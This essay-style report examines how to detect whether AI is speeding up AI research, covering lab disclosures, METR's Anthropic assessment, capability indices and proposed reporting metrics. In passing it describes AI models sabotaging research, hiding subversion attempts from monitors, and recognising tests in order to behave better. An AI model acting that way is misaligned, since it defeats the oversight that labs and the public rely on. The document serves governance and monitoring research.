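Even a perfect record of where ideas came from would cover only part of AI's contribution. An idea may come entirely from a person but reach the model months earlier because agents wrote the code and ran the tests. A list of central ideas also leaves out the many small fixes that incremental progress depends on. The interviews rely on memory, and researchers may give themselves more credit than a neutral observer would. The interviews may also understate what the newest agents contribute, because the ideas behind a model predate its release.

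The change between the two models is suggestive, but it involves only a few researchers in one area over a short period, so it isn't a trend. It fits the interviewees' views of current agents. Some said the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before using it at larger scale. iXBT quotes a pretraining researcher who still feels better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all sure this will last.

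### Many indicators or one index

OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's automation index have opposite weaknesses. The index reduces a whole research organisation to one number, 26%, which is easy to follow over time but depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. OpenAI's indicators show where agents are strong, where they fail, and that usage has grown far more than success. But dollars, success rates and interviews can't be added together, and a company that publishes many measures can choose which to put first. Neither approach measures how much progress would not have happened without AI, though OpenAI's gives critics more data to work with, as Naam's calculation shows.

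For outputs, OpenAI reports its models' scores on an internal version of the ECI. It has since released the perplexity of its pretrained models, another way of expressing pretraining loss. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and has improved greatly since, with a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

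A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the amount of data OpenAI had been publishing was amazingly valuable to the public. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic released its own pretraining figures a few days later.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google's main disclosure is a chapter on AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reports that the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research, acceleration and automation, as not reached. The site estimates a roughly 31% chance that the company will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

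Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* cites two figures from the safety report. AI writes more than 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, but as of September only 11.9% of code changes involved minimal human input. The first figure is a share of output, and the second is closer to a share of tasks led by AI. The gap shows that the share of AI-written code would be a misleading measure of automation. Anthropic's figures for code and for tasks led by AI are similarly far apart, although the two companies' measures are not directly comparable.

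Like OpenAI, Google also published success rates for tasks of different lengths. Naam estimates from these rates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The rates cover only one period, so they don't show how quickly the agents are improving. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the safety report's length of 217 pages but often could not tell what its scores meant.

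Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described a larger role for AI. In an interview with the Financial Times, he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He also said that human oversight would remain essential (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows gap with rivals*, 2026).

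On Google DeepMind's podcast, Kavukcuoglu said that agents now control part of the compute for developing Gemini and use it to run experiments. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in some parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train test models, and evaluate the results. The company plans to give agents a larger share of the compute. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) notes that it has not disclosed how large their current share is or which experiments they control. The size of the share would show how far the company trusts agents to decide what to test.

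Kavukcuoglu's remarks seem to conflict with the October finding of no significant acceleration. AI's role may have grown in the weeks between them, or he may have been using "recursive self-improvement" in the loose sense that includes any help from AI. Tamindir reports that he attributed the release of four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks largely to AI's help. But these models are variants for different uses rather than successive generations, and spending could also help explain the pace, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure and related projects in 2026. The October finding deserves more weight because Google reached it while assessing a model against written thresholds, whereas a chief executive has an incentive to present a competitive product as the result of a research breakthrough.

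Elon Musk has described each Grok model as built by the one before it. This too is an executive's remark, and it doesn't include how much of the work AI does at xAI or how much faster that work goes. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency and says Google has started to follow it. He urges Anthropic and other AI companies to compete with them on how much they publish.

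## Do outside measures show that progress has sped up?

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. Outsiders can check this without settling who had which idea or wrote which code. They need scores for many models on one scale, and enough information to rule out other causes of faster progress, such as more compute. The scores are partly public, but the labs hold most of the other information. METR had access to both when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

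### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They asked whether the company's models were improving faster, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck was likely to end it. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

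METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates the ratio with an invented index whose annual gain rises from 15 points to 30. Thomas notes that the estimate varies with the choice of method by even more than the interval suggests. METR also found that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating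 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express lists three newer models from the previous six months, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Their internal scores rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. As thezvi points out, one could still argue for that view using public models alone.

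METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, because that would probably require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, and METR ruled out the most obvious other explanation, faster growth in training compute. Its published finding on compute covers only training, so readers cannot see how it weighed extra staff or extra compute for experiments. Better data and better organisation could also explain some of the acceleration if they arrived at the same time as better agents.

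METR lists limitations that could make its estimate too low or too high, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

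Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic cut parts of the roughly 100-page report, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was still free to publish its conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of individual bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

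Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of them. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. It has criticised Anthropic when it thought the company's evidence was weak.

METR's *Updates* lists a separate review, also dated 5 November, of Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared the public and private versions of that report with other internal data, and KSL quotes its finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the new assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The public evidence alone does not establish this, since a factor of 1.9 is slightly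 less than a doubling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders can check part of METR's result against the public ECI. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year. OpenAI reports 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index, but the two versions may use different tests.

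In November 2026 Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score. A straight line through the records up to June, extended to 9 November, reaches about 168, so the new record was about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it.

The same scores allow a rough test of METR's figure of 1.9. The table compares the average pace before and after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, starting from its release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The second column shows the best model from any company.

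| | Anthropic's best model | Best model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 points a year | 14.8 points a year |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 points a year (1.7 times as fast) | 18.0 points a year (1.2 times as fast) |
| September 2025 to November 2026 | 24.3 points a year (1.9 times as fast) | 21.6 points a year (1.5 times as fast) |

The ratio for Anthropic's public models is almost the same as the ratio in METR's internal data. But the field sped up less, because part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score of any model when it came out, while Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5. Anthropic had therefore been improving more slowly than its competitors in the earlier period, which is one reason METR gave for why it may have overestimated the acceleration.

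These ratios depend heavily on a few models. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the June record holder, runs from 159 to 166. Scores for the same model can also differ by almost a point between Epoch's datasets.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a previous 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. AI doing research probably had little to do with it, because agents barely existed then. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning are more likely causes. Faster progress is expected under RSI, but new training methods can also produce it.

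Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this earlier speed-up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the older data and checked how well they predicted the following months. On the first three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

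The WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their training on such conditions. Also, only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up equally on all kinds of work. The other three measures rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

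### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure the same trend in hours of human work. METR (2026) found that on its original set of tasks, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the newer trend, puts it at 3.5 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8-fold if it doubles every four.

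METR's test has too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the test must include tasks that the model usually fails. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. As a result, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

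Adding harder tasks is slow because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. After it expanded the set in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. With that much uncertainty, a change in the doubling time from four months to three would take more than a year to become clear, because after six months the faster trend would be only 1.4 times as high as the slower one.

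### The jump in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It scored about 161 on the AECI, compared with about 153 for Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, estimates that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

The size of the acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. Anthropic calculated that if it starts at Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it starts at Opus 4.6, progress went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The second figure comes from a single two-month interval, so an early or late announcement would have changed it greatly. Time horizons could not provide a check, because the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours and estimates of Mythos Preview's horizon were longer than that. Benjamin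 Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 hours from the AECI, and forecastingaifutures estimated 87.

Todd considered four explanations and found the first two the most plausible.

- **Chance or catching up.** One model is weak evidence of a new trend, and Anthropic had been behind its competitors. When outsiders converted the AECI score to Epoch's public scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's existing trend.
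- **More compute and a larger model.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Such an increase brings future gains forward, but a lab can't repeat it every two months.
- **General skills.** A model that learns to plan and correct its own errors might suddenly manage much longer tasks. One of Todd's readers objected that a junior programmer who can finish a project of several weeks is not thereby ready to lead one of several years.
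- **AI's help with the research.** To explain six months of progress in two, AI would have had to triple the pace. Greenblatt thought that researchers were really about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd converted into progress about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic also ruled out the last explanation by interviewing the people behind the advances. It confidently attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is more direct evidence than any trend line, but Anthropic withheld the details from the public and shared more of them only with outside reviewers.

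The evidence that the model was trained with an unusually large amount of compute is mixed. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train it. That is roughly what the industry's long-term trend would predict, according to forecastingaifutures, but it could still have been a large increase for Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.7 appeared nine days after the announcement and was back on the old trend. forecastingaifutures took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 seems to belong to a smaller class of model, and Anthropic had little time to use Mythos Preview in developing it.

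Later results are evidence against a one-off gain. Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend, and by November both the AECI and the public ECI were well above their earlier trend lines. The first jump could still have had causes other than AI. According to METR, AI's contribution to the acceleration grew over the year, so people and a larger model may have started it and AI may have sustained it.

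Besides the labs' tests, Todd looked at revenue and the price of compute. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined revenue can grow faster even if no company's growth rate rises. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

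The price of renting AI chips had been falling by about 30% a year but then rose 30% in four months. Prices should rise if agents are becoming more valuable faster than companies can add chips, but they would also rise if customers wanted more of the coding tools that already existed. Rental prices therefore can't show how fast research is moving.

### Tracking the pace by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring progress towards these limits by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

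perplexity = e^L

L is the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

Perplexity avoids some of the other measures' problems. It requires no human time estimates or judge, and the test can't run out of difficult tasks, because ordinary text is never perfectly predictable. An outside evaluator could calculate it from new text the lab had not seen. Models divide text into tokens differently, though, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that, for instance by measuring loss per character.

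In his reply for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's data support his objection, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity even though Epoch scores them at 126 and 153 on the ECI. A limit based on perplexity would have missed almost all of that 27-point gain, which equals nearly two years of progress at the recent pace.

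Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are related because a lab near the limit could stop improving its pretraining and use the compute for reinforcement learning, which would make its models more capable without lowering their pretraining perplexity. It could also deliberately make a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test.

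The objections are stronger against using perplexity as a limit than against using it as one indicator among several. If loss fell faster than the growth in compute would predict, the lab's pretraining methods would be improving, and the ECI cannot show that improvement separately. But either people or AI could have made the improvement.

### How a threshold would appear in the data

A single change from one steady pace to another, like the one in 2024, does not show that the feedback loop is running away. In the growth model, a runaway loop makes the pace keep rising, even when compute grows no faster than before. The pace would also keep rising for a while, without any threshold, if AI gradually took over more of the work. And if the last human tasks limit overall progress, as can happen under Amdahl's law, the pace could stay nearly constant and then jump.

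Suppose the ECI is now rising by 28 points a year, twice its trend since 2024. The table gives one invented example of each pattern.

| Pattern | Points gained in each of the next four quarters | Total after six months | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single speed-up, already over | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 14 | 28 |
| AI's help grows steadily | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 15 | 34 |
| Runaway loop, each gain 25% larger than the last | 7, 8.8, 10.9, 13.7 | 16 | 40 |
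| Sudden step after nine months | 7, 7, 7, 21 | 14 | 42 |

After six months, the four totals are within two points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After a year, the runaway loop and the sudden step have similar totals and can be distinguished only by their quarterly gains. By then, progress in the runaway loop is about twice as fast as at the start.

Anthropic's recent estimates are only tentative evidence of the beginning of such a rise. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, the card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9. If the pace had doubled once and stayed there, adding newer models should not have kept raising the estimate. But all three figures are within METR's confidence interval, and they cover different sets of models.

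If scores rise faster only on mathematics and coding, the cause could be more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If scores also sped up on tests like WeirdML, which labs have not targeted, that would be better evidence that research in general has accelerated.

The timing of releases can also make a gradual change look sudden, or hide a sudden one. If a lab improves its models smoothly but releases one only every few months, its public scores will rise in jumps. If it crossed a threshold with an unreleased model, its public scores would not change until it released that model or a successor.

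## What should labs report, and who could check it?

Outsiders could notice a transition in time only if the labs' figures change early, are published often and can be verified. Most proposals for better reporting meet only some of these conditions.

### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The most detailed proposal comes from Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. Their metrics measure how much research AI does, whether safety research keeps up with work on capabilities, and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

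| Group | What a lab would measure | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI's scores on research tasks | Models may have seen the answers in training. |
| | 2. Scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | The gap depends on how skilled the people are. |
| | 3. Share of planted sabotage attempts that oversight catches | A model told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted. |
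| | 4. Results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Models can recognise a test and behave better. |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | The gain may come from larger training runs. |
| Survey-based | 6. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Staff may leave out tasks they no longer do. |
| | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it. |
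| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Software misses thinking done away from a screen. |
| | 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Some defects go unnoticed. |
| | 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts that escape detection lower the count. |
| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Funding and the job market also affect hiring. |
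| | 12. How compute divides among activities | Labs may define the activities differently. |
| | 13. Compute's share of research spending | Chip prices also affect it. |
| | 14. What AI may do, and with whose approval | Practice may differ from the written rules. |

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of these metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time to act once they look worrying. They also warn that the metrics might not show the transition. Amdahl's law implies that automating the last human task, such as setting the research direction, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

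Staff numbers would be a particularly poor warning in that case. People become more valuable while they do the one task AI can't do, so a lab might keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needed them.

### Spending and time

Capital share is one of the easiest metrics to produce, because labs already keep the accounts it needs:

capital share = compute spending on research ÷ total research spending

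Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. The next year it spends $18 billion on compute, mostly to run agents, and its other costs stay the same, so the share rises to 90%. But one large training run could have added the same $10 billion without any more automation. If chip prices had halved instead and the lab had done the same work as before, the share would have fallen to 67%.

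Compute's share of research spending also has little room to rise at a lab where it is already high. A seemingly small increase from 90% to 95% means that compute spending has gone from 9 to 19 times all other research spending. A lab that wanted to appear less automated could also record its agents' compute as a cost of serving customers.

A breakdown of compute by activity would help with both problems. Chan and colleagues suggest watching whether compute for a lab's own agents grows faster than compute for its customers, which would help separate automation from company growth. A lab could classify jobs automatically as staff submit them to the cluster and publish the totals every quarter.

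Tracking how researchers spend their time could give earlier notice, since a lab could update the figures every week. AI software would classify what researchers have on their screens, separating tasks such as writing code and designing experiments from directing AI and reviewing its work. The table gives an invented example for a 40-hour week.

| Activity | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 20 hours | 5 hours |
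| Directing agents | 4 hours | 15 hours |
| Reviewing AI's work | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Meetings and other work | 6 hours | 6 hours |

The move from coding to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. Review time has doubled, but if the agents now produce five times as much, people spend 60% less time reviewing each piece of work. The six hours spent choosing and designing experiments matter most for the transition, because if they began to fall while research sped up, AI might be taking over the last human tasks.

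Researchers could also spend less time on these tasks because the company's priorities had changed. The software can't distinguish careful review from a quick look at code left open on the screen, and employees who knew their lab published review time could leave AI-written code open while they did something else. Many would also object to being monitored.

### Oversight

A lab would measure how well people oversee AI's work by randomly sampling code changes, analyses and training logs. For each item, it would record the kind of review done, any defects found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find.

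Defect rates can be misleading. Suppose people reviewed 600 of 1,000 AI-written changes, and serious defects later turned up in 5% of those and 4% of the rest. The reviewed changes probably had more defects because the lab sent its riskiest changes for review, not because review made the code worse. Recent work also tends to look better than it is, because its defects have had less time to surface. A lab could correct for this by counting only the defects found within a fixed period after each change, such as 90 days. But a lab could also improve its figures by looking less hard for defects.

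A count of real subversion attempts is hard to interpret without knowing what share of planted attempts the monitors catch. If monitors catch 80% of planted attempts and flag 40 real ones in a quarter, the true number would be about 50, assuming real attempts are equally easy to catch. It would be higher if models hid real attempts better than the planted ones were hidden. Some flagged incidents might also be cases where a model misunderstood an instruction rather than deliberate sabotage.

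Outsiders can help find the weaknesses in a lab's monitoring. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026: one at Anthropic by a METR employee working alone, and one at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Two of GovAI's metrics track the decisions that people may hand over to AI last. The first is a survey that staff would complete whenever they approved something important, such as a large training run or the division of compute between teams. They would report whether AI had produced the options and whether people had adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Chan and colleagues rate the answers as highly sensitive because they would reveal how a company makes its strategic decisions.

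The second metric is the list of permissions. If a lab stopped requiring a person's approval for large training runs, the list would change that day, possibly before the pace of research did. Of the 14 metrics, this one is the most likely to give advance notice of a sudden jump caused by a change in the rules. However, people may approve requests without reading them, so it would help to know how many they refuse.

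### Indicators from CSET, RAND and the Institute for Progress

Toner and colleagues thought three of their indicators were both especially easy to collect and especially valuable: the length of the tasks AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions. They considered the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI valuable but harder to measure. One suggestion was to estimate the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author.

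Toner and colleagues also distinguish between early and late evidence. Tests of a model can give early warning, because a lab can't hand a task to AI until AI is able to do it, but they reflect real work poorly. Company records describe real work but tend to show a change only after it has happened, so outsiders need both kinds of evidence.

One option they discuss is a two-tier system, in which governments receive detailed, sensitive information and the public receives a more general report. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. These totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide a transition at a single lab. If one of five equal labs doubled its compute for AI-directed experiments, the total would rise by only 20%.

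RAND has a shorter list. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier labs or leading hardware vendors on three quantities:

- the share of research that AI has automated
- the compute that goes to AI-directed experiments
- the extent to which improvements in models come from AI's ideas

Anthropic's automation index is a start on the first, and OpenAI's interviews with its researchers offer some evidence on the third. The second, the share of compute that agents control, may be the most useful for detecting a transition, because it shows how far a lab trusts agents to choose experiments and because the cluster keeps a record of it. Google DeepMind lets agents control some of its compute but has not disclosed the share.

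"AI-directed" would still need a precise definition. If an agent proposes an experiment and a researcher approves it in two seconds, one lab might count it as AI-directed and another as human-directed. Labs could avoid this by recording separately who proposed each experiment and who approved it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, goes further in an August 2026 report. Its first recommendation is that labs voluntarily publish information about general AI capabilities, AI's research skills and their own use of AI in research, including a breakdown of what drove progress, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, better data or new algorithms. IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical risks are manageable because most leading US and Chinese labs probably already understand the general technical measures. It makes an exception for some recent breakthroughs.

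Second, IFP recommends that Congress require labs to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research, the incidents that occur, and the documents that describe how models should behave. IFP would also protect whistleblowers by law. It does not recommend legally requiring labs to report the automation figures.

This would make the best evidence of a transition depend on the labs' goodwill. A lab could publish its figures for years and stop in the quarter they became alarming, although its silence would be noticeable if competitors kept reporting. Compulsory incident reports would not solve this problem, because research could accelerate greatly without any incident. In March 2025, METR recommended that the US government measure the degree of research automation at leading developers. Such measurement would depend less on what companies chose to publish.

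### Open research and open internal models

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more radical approach, called total research transparency, as part of a plan for an arms-control agreement between the United States and China. Everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. Anyone could also run any experiment a lab researcher could run. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data would stay protected.

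Outsiders would then not have to decide in advance which metric to use to detect a transition. Researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could watch the work as it happened and point out anything dangerous. But companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. People could read only a tiny part of what tens of thousands of agents produce, so they would probably need AI to search the rest.

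Under a narrower idea, internal model transparency, a lab that starts using a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at other labs. The main purpose is to weaken the incentive to race, because a lab gains less from building a model that is excellent at AI research if its competitors can use it too.

It would also let outsiders score unreleased models as soon as staff began to use them, which would remove one of the main obstacles to measuring the pace independently. They would learn how good each model was but not how much AI had helped to make it.

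The rule would need strong enforcement, since a lab could offer competitors a weakened version or charge an absurd price. In the short run, it could also speed up AI progress overall by helping companies that are behind. Publishing benchmark scores for internal models would avoid these problems and give much of the same information about the pace of progress. Toner and colleagues consider the gap between internal and released models easy to report.

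METR asked for less in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that labs don't need to share everything about their unreleased models, but should disclose how they decide when to scale up and how they manage the risks of internal use. It also called for much stronger whistleblower protection, to give the public some assurance that labs follow these policies.

### What an auditor would need

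Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company seeking investment might overstate it. An auditor who receives only the finished figures cannot detect either misstatement, so the audit has to start from the underlying records.

To check an index like Anthropic's, the auditor would choose a random sample of tasks and have people rate them without seeing AI's ratings. Suppose the sample contains 500 tasks and AI puts 130 of them (26%) at AL4. The human raters agree on 100 of those and add 20 that AI had placed lower, for a total of 120 (24%). The totals are close, but the raters disagree with AI on 50 tasks. If the balance between AI's too-high and too-low ratings shifted the next year, the index could change even if the work had not.

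With 500 tasks, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, enough to confirm a rise from 1% to 26% but not one from 26% to 28%. Two people should rate each task so that the auditor can tell the AI's errors from ordinary disagreement between raters.

The sample can contain only work that left a record. To look for missing work, an auditor could ask randomly chosen employees what they did the previous week and check whether the index includes it. Interviews would also help show whether people really make the decisions they formally approve. They would work best if the auditor chose whom to interview and no managers were present.

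An auditor can use compute logs to check a lab's report without relying on anyone's opinion. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the chip-hours the lab reports in each category add up to only 180 million, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 36 million. The auditor can also reclassify a random sample of jobs to see whether the lab labelled them correctly.

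Comparisons between labs also need shared definitions. One company might count a quick glance as human review, while another counts only a detailed check. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs could pay outside organisations to collect the data with a standard method. Payment by the labs would create a conflict of interest, which an industry fund or a government could reduce by choosing and paying the organisations instead.

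### What embedded evaluators can publish

Anthropic has promised access for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. METR's assessment last autumn is a separate project, but it gives an idea of what such evaluators might be able to publish.

Anthropic could remove non-public information but not METR's overall conclusions about risk, and METR could say whether those conclusions depended significantly on the removed evidence. According to the German version on uncutnews.ch, the report also contains a table of the important evidence that METR could or could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. These terms still gave METR more freedom than it had in May, when Anthropic could veto publication.

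In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. Readers could rely less on METR's judgement if a second group with the same access reached its own conclusions before seeing METR's.

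The assessment also came late, about a year after the acceleration it measured began. Evaluators who stayed at the company could report such a change within months.

Outside reviewers would need to be able to discuss what they saw. During METR's first embedded exercise, a single employee had to keep the findings even from their own manager for three weeks. Labs have some reason for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

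IFP would also place government staff inside the labs to follow major research projects and the use of internal models. They would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre of AI expertise. IFP wants the centre to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. Government staff might be able to see more than a nonprofit could, but the public might learn less from them.

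METR plans to combine several of these approaches. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes research on capabilities, monitoring and risk that would inform both companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. METR has since piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

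The pilots also showed the limits of asking companies questions from outside. Every question in METR's questionnaire had to have a clear connection to misalignment, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, could follow up on findings they had not predicted.

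### A specimen quarterly report

The table shows an example of a report that a lab could publish each quarter, with a way for outsiders to check each item. The lab and all the figures are invented.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that AI leads, weighted by the hours people used to spend on them | 31% | 36% | People rerate 500 random tasks |
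| Experimental compute for experiments that AI proposed | 12% | 22% | Auditor reclassifies a sample of jobs |
| Main improvements that began with an AI idea | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Interviews and project records |
| Researchers' time spent choosing and designing experiments | 15% | 11% | Time records and interviews |
| Serious defects found in AI's work within 90 days of its completion | 1.2% | 1.3% | Auditor re-examines a random sample |
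| Planted sabotage attempts caught | 91% | 84% | Outside team plants the attempts |
| Capital share of research spending | 88% | 89% | Company accounts |
| Best internal model's lead over the lab's best public model on the ECI | 4 points | 9 points | Evaluator runs the tests |
| Largest training run that agents may start without approval | None | 1% of the cluster for a day | Access settings and logs |

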